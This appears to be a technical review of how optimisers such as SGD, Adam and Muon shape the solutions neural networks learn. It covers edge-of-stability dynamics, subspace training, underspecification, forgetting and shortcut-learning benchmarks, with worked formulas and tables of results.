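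Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, build on an explanation by Damian and colleagues for why GD does not diverge. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Each step changes them roughly as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x, and y → y + η(α − βx²/2).

α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β (no longer the momentum constant) measures how strongly the swings reduce it. When the sharpness is above the limit, y is positive and the swings grow. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness falls, and the swings shrink when the sharpness drops below the limit. The term βx²/2 comes from the third derivative of the loss. For a quadratic loss that derivative is zero, so SGD's loss grows exponentially in the large-step phase of the regression theorem, while a network's loss can stay level.

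With cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, sharpness usually drops late in training because the loss becomes less curved as the classifier's margins grow. The finished model's sharpness can therefore be below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

### Larger steps and smoother functions

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, proved that the step size can restrict the function a network computes, not just its weights. They studied networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative values and pass positive values through), trained with squared loss. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces that meet at kinks.

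Many settings of the weights give the same f, but at an exact fit all of them have a sharpness of at least

1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx.

The integral adds up the changes in slope at the kinks, each multiplied by a weight g(x) that depends on the training inputs. GD and SGD can settle stably only at a minimum whose sharpness is at most 2/η. Together, these two conditions give

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

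A larger step size therefore allows less bending. Suppose the training inputs are −1 and 1, and the correct answer to both is 1. Consider a V-shaped exact fit with a single kink at 0, where g is about 0.354. The bound then limits how far the V can dip at the unseen input 0:

| Step size | Largest change in slope | Lowest possible output at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.9 | −12.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | −1.1 |
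| 1 | 1.4 | 0.29 |

Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network with GD until it was near a minimum, then tripled the step size. The loss jumped, and the run ended at a different minimum, where the network computed a smoother function. In linear regression, by contrast, the step size does not affect the solution that GD converges to.

The restriction is strongest near the centre of the training inputs, weakens towards their edges and disappears outside their range. In one run with a large step size, the learned function was flat in the middle but bent considerably beyond the training data. The theorem therefore does not constrain the function on inputs more extreme than any in training, which are often the ones that matter for safety. It also does not extend to deep linear networks, where minima that compute different functions can be equally sharp, so stability does not favour one function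 over another.

### The edge of stability with mini-batches

SGD's sharpness usually settles below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found another quantity that does settle at 2/η. They call it Batch Sharpness and define it as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²],

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch B, and E is the average over batches. It is a Rayleigh quotient that uses each batch's own curvature.

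The two-example regression case shows why the batch's curvature matters. At the starting point (0.6, 0.6), the largest eigenvalue of the full loss is 4, but Batch Sharpness with one example per batch is about 7.6. With a step size of 0.275, the limit 2/η is about 7.3, so GD is stable and SGD is not. This is why the two methods approached the solution from different directions.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained three kinds of network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there across a range of batch sizes and step sizes. When they reduced the batch size partway through training, the loss spiked, even though the sharpness of the full loss was below 2/η before and after the change. The sharpness of the full loss therefore could not have been what limited training. Adding noise to GD reproduced SGD's lower sharpness only when the noise kept the structure of mini-batches.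 They tested only image classification and did not study momentum or Adam. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends the analysis to momentum and warns that a fluctuating loss does not by itself show that SGD has reached its stability limit.

Liao and colleagues explain the lower sharpness by adding mini-batch noise to the equations for x and y. If the noise along the steepest direction has variance σ², each step adds η²σ² to the mean square of x. The swings can stay at a steady size only if the other part of the update shrinks them, which requires y to be negative. Solving for the balance gives

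sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α).

In Liao and colleagues' tests, the limit was 200. A fully connected network settled at 207.8 with GD and 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the figures were about 202 and 131. The formula predicts that the gap between GD and SGD is inversely proportional to batch size. In the fully connected network, the gap was inversely proportional to batch size to the power 1.27, fairly close to the predicted power of 1. However, Andreyev and Beneventano found no single power law across their networks. Liao and colleagues tested only the relative sizes of the gaps, because the absolute prediction depends heavily on how they measure α.

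### Training without the steepest directions

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient of a classifier soon comes to lie almost entirely along the few eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, about as many as there are classes. The space these eigenvectors span is called the dominant subspace, and the remaining directions form the bulk subspace. The paper suggested that learning may happen mostly in the dominant subspace.

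Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this suggestion directly. They trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a small transformer on movie reviews. Once the dominant part of the gradient had more than 95% of the gradient's length, they continued training in one of three ways:

- **SGD** made the usual updates.
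- **Dom-SGD** kept only the part of each update in the dominant subspace.
- **Bulk-SGD** kept only the part in the bulk subspace.

Dom-SGD stopped reducing the loss, and over long runs the loss slowly rose. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss as well as ordinary SGD did, although it discarded most of each update. The convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy at the switch, so the result is not limited to the end of training.

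Mini-batch noise explains most of this when steps are small. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to GD, the gradient left the dominant subspace almost at once, and it returned to that subspace when they switched back, but the two methods followed nearly the same path. The loss is like a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Noise pushes SGD slightly up the sides, where the gradient points mostly across the valley, but progress comes from moving along the floor.

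They illustrate this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At (0.01, 0.5), nearly all the distance to the minimum is along the flat y-axis. The gradient is (10, 0.5), so about 99.9% of its length is along the steep x-axis. Updates along x alone soon stop reducing the loss, while updates along y alone remove most of it.

At the edge of stability, GD's gradient also lies in the dominant subspace, this time because the weights oscillate across the valley. Updates restricted to that subspace again failed to reduce the loss. This alignment also means that GD's gradient does not always favour flat directions. Chen and colleagues proved something similar for GD near a fixed minimum when the step size is just below the stability limit.

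Adam's updates lie less in the dominant subspace than GD's, but restricting them to it stopped progress for Adam too. In the transformer, Song and colleagues measured how far each optimiser moved in each subspace relative to the gradient. For plain GD, the ratio was 0.01 in both subspaces. For Adam with momentum, it was 0.0004 in the dominant subspace and 2.66 in the bulk, so Adam made most of its progress in directions where GD moves slowly.

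Later work supports these findings. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives a range of step sizes in which dominant updates raise the loss while bulk updates lower it. In *BSFA* (2025), resizing the bulk updates strongly affected training speed, while resizing the dominant ones mainly affected stability. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same division when several machines train separately and periodically combine their updates.

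### Gradient direction and final direction

Song and colleagues' results show that the gradient can lie along the steepest directions without learning happening there. This weakens Wu and colleagues' evidence from networks. At (0.01, 0.5) in the valley example, the relative Rayleigh quotient is 0.998 for the gradient but 0.0014 for the remaining error. Mini-batch noise alone could therefore give SGD a higher quotient than GD, even if the remaining error lay along flat directions for both. Noise is a less obvious explanation for the gap between the two SGD schedules, because both finish with the same batch size and a step size of 0.001.

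The results do not contradict the regression theorems, which predict that with small steps, SGD's remaining error lies along flat directions, as in the valley example. SGD approaches the minimum along the steepest direction only if it starts with a large step size and then switches to a small one. Song and colleagues kept the step size constant in every experiment, so they did not test this case.

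In the two-example regression case, ten epochs with the large step leave the weights at about (3.7, 0.0002). While the step size stays large, updates along the steep first axis only increase the loss, much as Dom-SGD did. After the step size drops, updates along that axis remove almost all the loss. Switching a network to Dom-SGD or Bulk-SGD just after such a drop would test more directly whether the theorem describes networks.

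The dominant updates may also affect the finished model even though they do not reduce the loss. Song and colleagues found that Dom-SGD lowers sharpness, while Bulk-SGD raises it faster than ordinary SGD does. In the networks that Mulayoff and colleagues studied, sharpness limits how much the function can bend between training examples. Removing the dominant updates could therefore produce a different function with the same training loss.

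Song and colleagues leave the implications for generalisation to future work. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used Bulk-SGD from the first step on a subset of CIFAR-10. Bulk-SGD often matched or exceeded SGD's test accuracy when training converged, but it frequently diverged at larger step sizes. Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so this comparison does not show that the two methods learn the same function.

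## Comparisons of networks with equal test error

A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data resembling the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that such models can behave very differently after deployment. They retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, changing only choices such as the random seed. They ran stress tests, which compare subgroups, shift the mix of inputs or alter one feature of an input. Models with about the same ordinary test scores varied in their stress-test results.

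In an underspecified problem, the data do not determine which rule the model should learn, so reruns can have different faults. A model with the right rule may be among the equally accurate ones, but the ordinary test cannot identify it. Retraining does not help when the data themselves are flawed. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped to predict the training labels, so any model trained for accuracy on those images would tend to use them. D'Amour and colleagues include step-size schedules among the choices that can affect deployed behaviour when a problem is underspecified. A change of optimiser matters in practice, though, only if it makes more difference than a new random seed.

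### Three optimisers on a forecasting task

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, measured this for networks that use the previous 100 days of data to forecast how much the prices of S&P 500 stocks will fluctuate the next day. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a small Transformer, each separately with SGD, Adam and Muon. They tuned the step size and weight decay for each of the twelve combinations and ran each with 13 random seeds. The training data ended in 2019, and the test set had 564,795 observations from May 2020 to December 2024.

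The average test errors were close, ranging from 0.575 to 0.591 when measured as mean squared error divided by the variance of the quantity to forecast. Only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations had significantly different averages after correction for multiple tests. This does not prove that the rest were equal, especially for the CNN and LSTM with SGD, whose errors varied widely between seeds. Cortesi and colleagues therefore also tested for equivalence. With a tolerance of 0.005, less than 1% of the typical error, 31 of the 66 pairs passed, including Adam and Muon on all four architectures.

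To compare the forecasts themselves, they define the distance between two models f and g as

D(f, g) = √(mean of (f(x) − g(x))² over the test inputs).

Let W_A be the average distance between two runs of optimiser A, W_B the same for optimiser B, and C the average distance between a run of A and a run of B. The ratio of across-optimiser to within-optimiser disagreement is

R = C / ((W_A + W_B)/2).

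For the MLP, two Adam runs differ by 0.0400 on average, two Muon runs by 0.0119, and an Adam run and a Muon run by 0.0539, so R is 2.08.

R can exceed 1 even if the two optimisers produce the same forecasts on average, because one optimiser's forecasts may vary more between runs. For the MLP, that difference in variability alone would give an R of about 1.14. Cortesi and colleagues also report a stricter ratio, which divides C by the larger of W_A and W_B.

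| Adam and Muon | R (95% interval) | Stricter ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 2.08 (1.81–2.39) | 1.35 (1.13–1.61) |
| CNN | 1.38 (1.29–1.48) | 1.22 (1.05–1.42) |
| LSTM | 1.39 (1.24–1.56) | 1.33 (1.18–1.51) |
| Transformer | 1.13 (1.04–1.22) | 1.08 (0.89–1.31) |

Each architecture allows three pairings of optimisers, making twelve in all. The stricter ratio was above 1 in nine pairings, but its interval excluded the value 1 in only four.

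### The same starting weights and data order

In a second experiment, Cortesi and colleagues gave the three optimisers the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. They used three starting points per architecture, for 36 runs. For each pair of optimisers, the table shows the average distance between networks trained from the same start, divided by the larger of the two optimisers' average distances between networks trained from different starts.

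| Network | SGD and Adam | SGD and Muon | Adam and Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 3.3 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| CNN | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| LSTM | 5.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Transformer | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In eleven of the twelve comparisons, changing the optimiser moved the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as changing the starting weights. The largest ratios come from a smaller distance between repeated runs, not a larger optimiser effect. On the MLP, the distance between Adam and Muon was 0.0548, almost the same as in the first experiment, but the distance between repeated runs fell from 0.0400 to 0.0070. Repeated runs differed only in starting weights here, whereas in the first experiment they also differed in data order. An ordinary rerun changes both, so the first experiment's 13-seed ratios better show whether changing the optimiser matters more than rerunning the training.

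The exception was the Transformer trained with Adam and Muon, the pairing closest to current language models. The two optimisers' forecasts differed by 0.0315, against 0.0311 for different starting weights. The optimiser did have an effect, since the runs started identically and ended with different forecasts. But we would expect a difference of this size if changing the optimiser merely sent training along another arbitrary path, as new starting weights do. A small systematic difference is still possible, because R was slightly above 1 in the 13-seed experiment, although the stricter ratio's interval included 1. This Transformer had only two layers and a width of 128, so the result is weak evidence for or against a systematic difference in large language models.

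The optimiser's update rule may not account for all of the differences. The selected weight decay for the MLP was 0.01 with Adam and 0.91 with Muon, so the explicit penalty differed too. The models had matching test errors but fitted the training data unequally. The MLP's final training error was 0.439 with SGD, 0.447 with Adam and 0.450 with Muon. Of the four architectures, the Transformers had the closest training errors and the smallest distances between optimisers, so unequal fitting may explain part of the effect in the other three.

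### From forecasts to safety

Networks with similar test errors can make quite different predictions when the outcome is noisy. In the second experiment, the typical forecast error was 0.627. The MLPs trained with SGD and Adam differed by only 0.00002 in this error, although their forecasts differed by 0.059. Errors combine as squares, so adding an unrelated deviation of 0.059 to a forecast would raise its error only to √(0.627² + 0.059²), or about 0.630. Tasks with clear answers allow less disagreement. For example, two classifiers that are each wrong on 1% of test inputs can disagree on at most 2% of them. However, that limit applies only to inputs like those in the test, and safety failures may occur on quite different ones.

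Differences in forecasts can still affect decisions. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to build portfolios of the 20% of stocks with the highest predicted volatility, updated daily. On the test period, daily turnover (the share of the portfolio replaced) was 16.5% for the MLP trained with SGD and 10.7% for the one trained with Muon, with almost identical returns relative to risk. They compared one model per combination of architecture and optimiser, so the gap could partly reflect the random seed. Muon gave the lowest turnover for the MLP, but SGD gave the lowest for the CNN and LSTM.

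The study shows that an average test score can hide differences between optimisers, and its method of comparing them with reruns would also work for safety tests. But its data don't cover refusal, deception or harmful advice. It averages small numerical differences over ordinary market days, whereas in a safety failure the response to a rare request may change completely. The networks also did no better than simple linear models, so this task may constrain which solution a network learns unusually little.

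### Step size and Adam's rescaling

Cortesi and colleagues also tested the effect of step size by training an MLP with SGD for 20 more epochs, using either the original step size or a tenth of it. The two models' forecasts differed by 0.055, about as much as those of the models trained with SGD and Adam. However, the smaller step size led to a lower training error (0.432 instead of 0.441), so additional fitting may explain part of the difference.

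Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, try to separate these effects by comparing runs at matched training loss. They vary the strength of Adam's rescaling through an exponent p in the update

η m/(v + ε)^p,

where p = 0 gives SGD with momentum and p = ½ gives approximately Adam. On artificial tasks, the effect of the step size largely disappeared once they matched the training loss, but the effect of p remained. Much of what remained was the relative size of the updates to different parameters, which p controls directly, so this result alone does not show that the trained models behave differently.

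Their image-classification experiment is more informative about behaviour. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, and found that changing p changed which images had the highest loss. A larger p reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the worst ones. An average score would not show this trade-off, which matters when rare failures are the main concern.

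### Forgetting earlier tasks

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution they produce. A network's architecture limits the functions it can represent, and the optimiser further limits which of those training can reach. The choice of optimiser matters especially for fine-tuning, since a developer cannot easily change a pretrained model's architecture but can change the optimiser.

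Pascanu and colleagues' main example is forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. They trained small networks on three versions of the MNIST digits in sequence, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that, unlike AdamW, accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. All three optimisers started from the same weights, with ten seeds, and they stopped training on each task according to test error. After training on all three tasks, Shampoo had the best average performance across them, which Pascanu and colleagues attribute to less forgetting.

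They suggest that gradient descent moves many weights at once, overshoots and then corrects, spreading what the network learns over more of its weights than necessary. Shampoo avoids some of this movement, leaving more capacity for later tasks. In line with this explanation, hidden-unit activity varied in fewer directions in networks trained with Shampoo than in those trained with SGD or AdamW.

In another test, the network learned pairs of digits in turn, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair's images. The Adam network ended with high accuracy only on the final pair. The Shampoo network also forgot, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's step size did not remove the difference, so overly large steps do not fully explain Adam's forgetting.

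These experiments are more relevant to safety than a comparison of average test scores, because developers train language models in stages and later training could erase earlier safety training. But the experiments use tiny networks trained on digits, and Pascanu and colleagues describe them as closer to thought experiments than a contribution to methods. The experiments do not test whether a language model would forget how to refuse harmful requests.

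An optimiser can also favour solutions with few large weights. If we multiply each weight's gradient by a power of that weight's size, small weights barely move and many stay near zero. Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that reparameterising the model can have the same effect, so the line between optimiser and model depends partly on how we describe them. They argue that changing the optimiser may be easier than reparameterising.

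### The case for architecture and data

Other researchers argue that a network's architecture and training data mostly determine which solution it learns. One way to test this is to draw the network's weights at random and keep only the draws that fit the training data. If the resulting networks resemble trained ones, the optimiser has little effect on which solution is learned.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the probability that SGD reaches a given function with the probability of getting that function by random sampling. They defined a function by its labels on a test set, so models with equal accuracy but different mistakes counted as different functions. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks. They could not draw enough random networks to measure the random-sampling probability, so they estimated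 it with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two probabilities agreed closely on images, film reviews and radar data, and when Adam and three other adaptive methods replaced SGD. Under random sampling, the probabilities of different functions varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, with simple, low-error functions much more likely. Mingard and colleagues conclude that this bias in the architecture is the main reason networks generalise, though they still found small but measurable differences between optimisers. Their main experiments stopped at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy, so they do not cover the later training that the classification theorems describe.

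Mini-batch noise is not essential for good accuracy either. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with full batches and reached 95.67% accuracy, matching a strong SGD baseline. On a fixed, enlarged version of the dataset, SGD reached 95.2%. Longer full-batch training alone reached only 88.4%, and adding gradient clipping and an explicit penalty raised this to 95.1%. The experiment shows that other techniques can replace the effect of mini-batch noise on accuracy, but it does not show that the resulting models make the same mistakes as models trained with SGD.

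Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, which holds that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more space than those that do not. They reported that random networks with perfect training accuracy performed about as well as networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result partly to unusually large starting weights. With such weights, the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, so SGD almost stops before it can increase the margin.

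Peleg and Hein reproduced the near tie on 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, with 83.6% test accuracy for SGD and 82.8% for random networks. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but the random networks did not improve, because scaling a layer's weights does not change the labels these networks assign. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with random sampling, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Deeper networks did worse with both methods, which suggests that the architecture causes the decline.

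Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, argue that the answer depends on the amount of data. Drawing random networks until one fits is practical only for very small training sets, so they used a method from statistical physics that estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. They applied it to networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. These are the results for their basic network on MNIST:

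| Training images | Typical random network | Full-batch training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap generally, but not always, shrank with more data across three architectures and two datasets. With 600 images, it was still between 5 and 14 points. Extrapolating from this to language models would be speculative. The experiment also does not compare optimisers, because the training methods that Pakman and colleagues label GD and SGD both used Adam and differed only in batch size.

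Theory now shows that a network can generalise without any help from an optimiser. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network drawn uniformly at random from all those of width W and depth D that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is, with high probability, at most about

wdWD/n,

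ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that a large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways, so these solutions far outnumber the bad ones. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the bound grows with 300,000/n, even though the large network has about nine million weights.

The theorem covers new inputs drawn from the training distribution. It therefore explains why many different optimisers could produce accurate models, but it does not show whether those models agree on the inputs they get wrong. It also gives no guarantee for requests unlike the training data. Most of the experiments with random networks have the same limitation, since they compare average accuracy. Mingard and colleagues compare individual answers, but only on test inputs that resemble the training data.

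## Experiments with planted shortcuts

To find out which features a network has learned to use, researchers can plant a shortcut in its training data. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not when the model is later used. The training data also contain a core feature, which predicts the label everywhere. In the test data the two features point to different labels, so the model's answers show which one it relies on.

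In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks could tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s when each image had a small coloured patch in the corner. In the training images, the patch was red on every 0 and green on every 1 and 2. They trained one two-layer network with SGD and another with Adam, each until the training loss reached 0.005, then swapped the colours in the test images. The Adam-trained network classified 86% of these images correctly, compared with 66.6% for the SGD-trained network. The SGD-trained network also gave the same answer as a linear model on 95.5% of the images, compared with 84% for the Adam-trained network.

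Vasudeva and colleagues attribute the gap to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained with SGD to rely on simple features even when a more complex one predicts the label as well or better. They add that this bias often helps on inputs like the training data, but it does harm when the simple feature is a shortcut.

### A straight boundary and a bent one

They also prove that GD and sign descent can learn different functions from the same data. In their problem, two coordinates of the input, x₁ and x₂, carry information about the label. The negative examples form one cluster and the positive examples form two. In one experiment, the negative cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0), the positive clusters are centred at (0.225, ±0.3), and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of x₁ alone classifies most examples correctly. The best classifier also uses x₂ and predicts "positive"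 roughly when 2x₁ + |x₂| > 0, so its boundary bends at the origin.

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes max(0, w·x) for its own weight vector w, and the score is the sum of these outputs, each multiplied by a fixed output weight of +1 or −1. For a unit with output weight +1, the gradient has a large component along x₁ and a small one along x₂.

- **GD** moves the unit in proportion to these components, so the unit turns towards (1, 0). Units with output weight −1 turn towards (−1, 0). The network ends up predicting the sign of x₁, which is a straight boundary.
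- **Sign descent** moves the unit equally far along both axes. Depending on where it started, the unit ends up along (1, 1) or (1, −1). For units with output weight −1, the second component changes sign at every step and averages out, which leaves (−1, 0). In a very wide network, the sum of all the units is positive when 3x₁ + |x₂| is above zero.

For example, the network trained with sign descent correctly labels the point (−0.05, 0.25), which is closer to a positive cluster than to the negative one, but the network trained with GD does not.

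In this experiment, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.55 percentage points higher than GD's. But a straight boundary misclassifies about 0.6% of the examples, so Adam's bent boundary removed most of the errors.

The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions of unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss, which gives every example equal weight however well the model already fits it. It covers sign descent rather than Adam with momentum. Experiments with 5,000 examples, the logistic loss and full Adam gave similar boundaries, although Adam's was less bent with batches of 50 than with the full dataset. If the clusters shrink to single points, GD also learns a partly bent boundary, with about 15% of its units pointing towards one of the positive clusters. About 30% of sign descent's units then lie along (1, 1) or (1, −1).

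In the theorem's setting, x₁ predicts the label as well at test time as it does in training, so it is not a shortcut. The theorem concerns how many features the network uses, and experiments are needed to show what happens when one of those features stops predicting the label.

### Six benchmarks and their tuning

In most shortcut benchmarks, the shortcut agrees with the core feature on most training examples but not all. Researchers divide the test examples into groups by label and shortcut, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The table gives this worst-group accuracy for five of the benchmarks on which Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam. For the last one, it gives ordinary test accuracy.

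| Benchmark and task | Shortcut | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes: car or truck in the lower half of an image | Digit in the upper half | 0.8 ± 0.4% | 14.2 ± 3.2% |
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | Background | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
| CelebA: blonde hair or not | Gender | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% |
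| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% |
| Boolean features: a function of eight bits | One other bit | 89.6 ± 1.9% | 97.9 ± 0.7% |

Adam scores higher in every row, but on Waterbirds and CelebA its lead is smaller than the variation between its own runs. On Dominoes, random guessing would score about 50% in every group. Both networks scored below that, so they relied mainly on the digit. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training images instead of 95%, both scored close to zero.

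Tuning may explain part of the gap on the four benchmarks from Waterbirds to CivilComments. SGD used one fixed learning rate on each, while Adam's was chosen from two. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy over the groups was also almost 11 points lower than Adam's (73.0% against 83.7%), so its model was worse overall, not only on examples where the shortcut fails. On MultiNLI the averages were within two points, so the 13-point gap in worst-group accuracy is better evidence of a difference in shortcut use.

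The Boolean test is the best controlled. Vasudeva and colleagues searched over learning rates for both optimisers, used five random seeds and compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both had reached. The shortcut bit agreed with the label in 90% of examples. Both networks learned it early in training, but only the network trained with Adam later came to depend on it much less. The size of the gap depended on the starting weights. With the standard PyTorch initialisation, SGD reached 95.6% accuracy and Adam 97.3%.

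A network can also represent a feature without using it. To check for this on Dominoes, the researchers retrained only the last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for the SGD network and 84.7% for the Adam network, so both had learned a good deal about cars and trucks that their original last layers did not use.

### Components one at a time or all together

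Dragutinović and colleagues describe simplicity bias in terms of the order in which a network learns. They analyse a linear network with two layers, which multiplies the input by two weight matrices in turn. The relation between inputs and answers splits into components, each with a singular value s that measures its strength. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and training starts from tiny weights aligned with the components, the strength that the network has learned after time t is

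GD: s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1)e^(−2st)), and spectral gradient descent: min(t², s),

where σ₀ is the starting strength, which is close to zero for both methods. The table applies these formulas to components of strength 4 and 1, with σ₀ = 0.001 for GD.

| Time | GD, component 4 | GD, component 1 | Spectral, component 4 | Spectral, component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
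| 2 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.96 | 4 | 1 |

A unit of time may not mean the same number of steps for gradient descent (GD) and spectral gradient descent. When GD has learned all of the strong component, it has learned only 5% of the weak one. Spectral gradient descent increases both at the same rate and finishes the weak one first. Both methods end with the same function, but GD slows down along the way near a series of saddle points, where the network is a simpler model with only the strongest components. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute the speed advantage of spectral gradient descent to its avoiding these plateaus.

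They then tested whether this order of learning matters in a nonlinear network, using full Muon, mini-batches and a small convolutional classifier. Every training image contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel, whose position depended on the digit. Either feature alone predicted the label perfectly. In the conflicting test images, the pixel was in a different digit's position. The final network trained with SGD followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. They had tuned each optimiser's learning rate, and the result for SGD held steady when they extended training from 10 epochs to 100.

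Next they varied the brightness of the pixel and measured each network's peak accuracy on digits without any pixel. SGD had the higher peak accuracy when the pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was bright. This fits the linear theory, in which SGD learns the stronger feature first. If that feature is the digit, SGD makes little use of the pixel for a while. If it is the pixel, Muon's more even learning becomes an advantage. The same pattern appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

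Peak accuracy is a generous measure, because finding the peak requires images without the shortcut. A developer who did not know about the pixel would have no such images and could not tell when to stop training.

Both networks encoded both features, as on Dominoes. A linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could identify either the digit or the pixel with perfect accuracy. The optimiser changed how heavily the network relied on each feature.

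### Structure shared between tasks

Learning strong components first can also help a network find a rule that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues show this with a routing task, in which a linear network connects seven input sources to seven output destinations. Each source has its own input layer and its own way of encoding the numbers 1 to 4. Each destination has its own output layer, and all signals pass through a shared hidden layer. The correct output for a number is the same for every source and destination. Training covers only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs.

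Both SGD and spectral gradient descent fitted these 14 pairings perfectly. SGD's network also gave the right outputs for the 35 pairings left out of training, but spectral gradient descent's network did poorly on them because it had memorised each training pairing separately.

The difference comes from the way gradients add up. Under GD, a component of the hidden layer that serves many pairings gets gradient from all of them, so it grows much faster than one that serves a single pairing. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by giving the components equal steps. The effective ranks of the hidden layers support this explanation. The SGD network's was about 4, as many directions as the task needs, while the spectral network's was much higher. Both networks had converged, so early stopping or unequal fitting of the training data can't explain this difference.

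A similar test with a small transformer gave a less robust result. The network was trained to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The network trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, while those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW could not. But it lost this ability when the researchers replaced the squared loss with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or added the usual feed-forward layers. Most language models use all three, so this experiment is weak evidence of how they would behave.

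### Results in Muon's favour

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, start from the same theory but judge Muon more favourably. They study data in which some classes or groups are rare. In their linear model, each class has its own component, and common classes have stronger components than rare ones. GD therefore learns the common classes first, while spectral gradient descent learns all classes at the same rate.

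In one example, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. By the paper's formulas, the loss on the rarest class is 0.145 when spectral gradient descent has just fitted it, then rises to 0.169 as training continues on the other two. GD's loss on that class falls towards 0.169 without going below it. Both methods end at the same weights, so spectral gradient descent helps the rarest class only if training stops early.

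Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed with this account:

- **Coloured digits.** The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and the background colour agreed with the answer in 99% of training images. Muon did better than momentum versions of normalised GD and sign descent on images with the unusual colour, especially early in training. Colour accounts for the strongest components of these images, as the theory requires.
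- **Rare image classes.** On a version of CIFAR-10 where some classes had 20 times as many images as others, Muon reached about 20% accuracy on the rare classes after one epoch. The other two methods were still below 10%.
- **Dominoes.** Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD throughout training. Adam started more slowly than Muon but ended at a similar level.
- **MultiNLI and CelebA.** Muon beat SGD in the worst group on both. Adam was slightly ahead of Muon on MultiNLI and about level with it on CelebA after longer fine-tuning.

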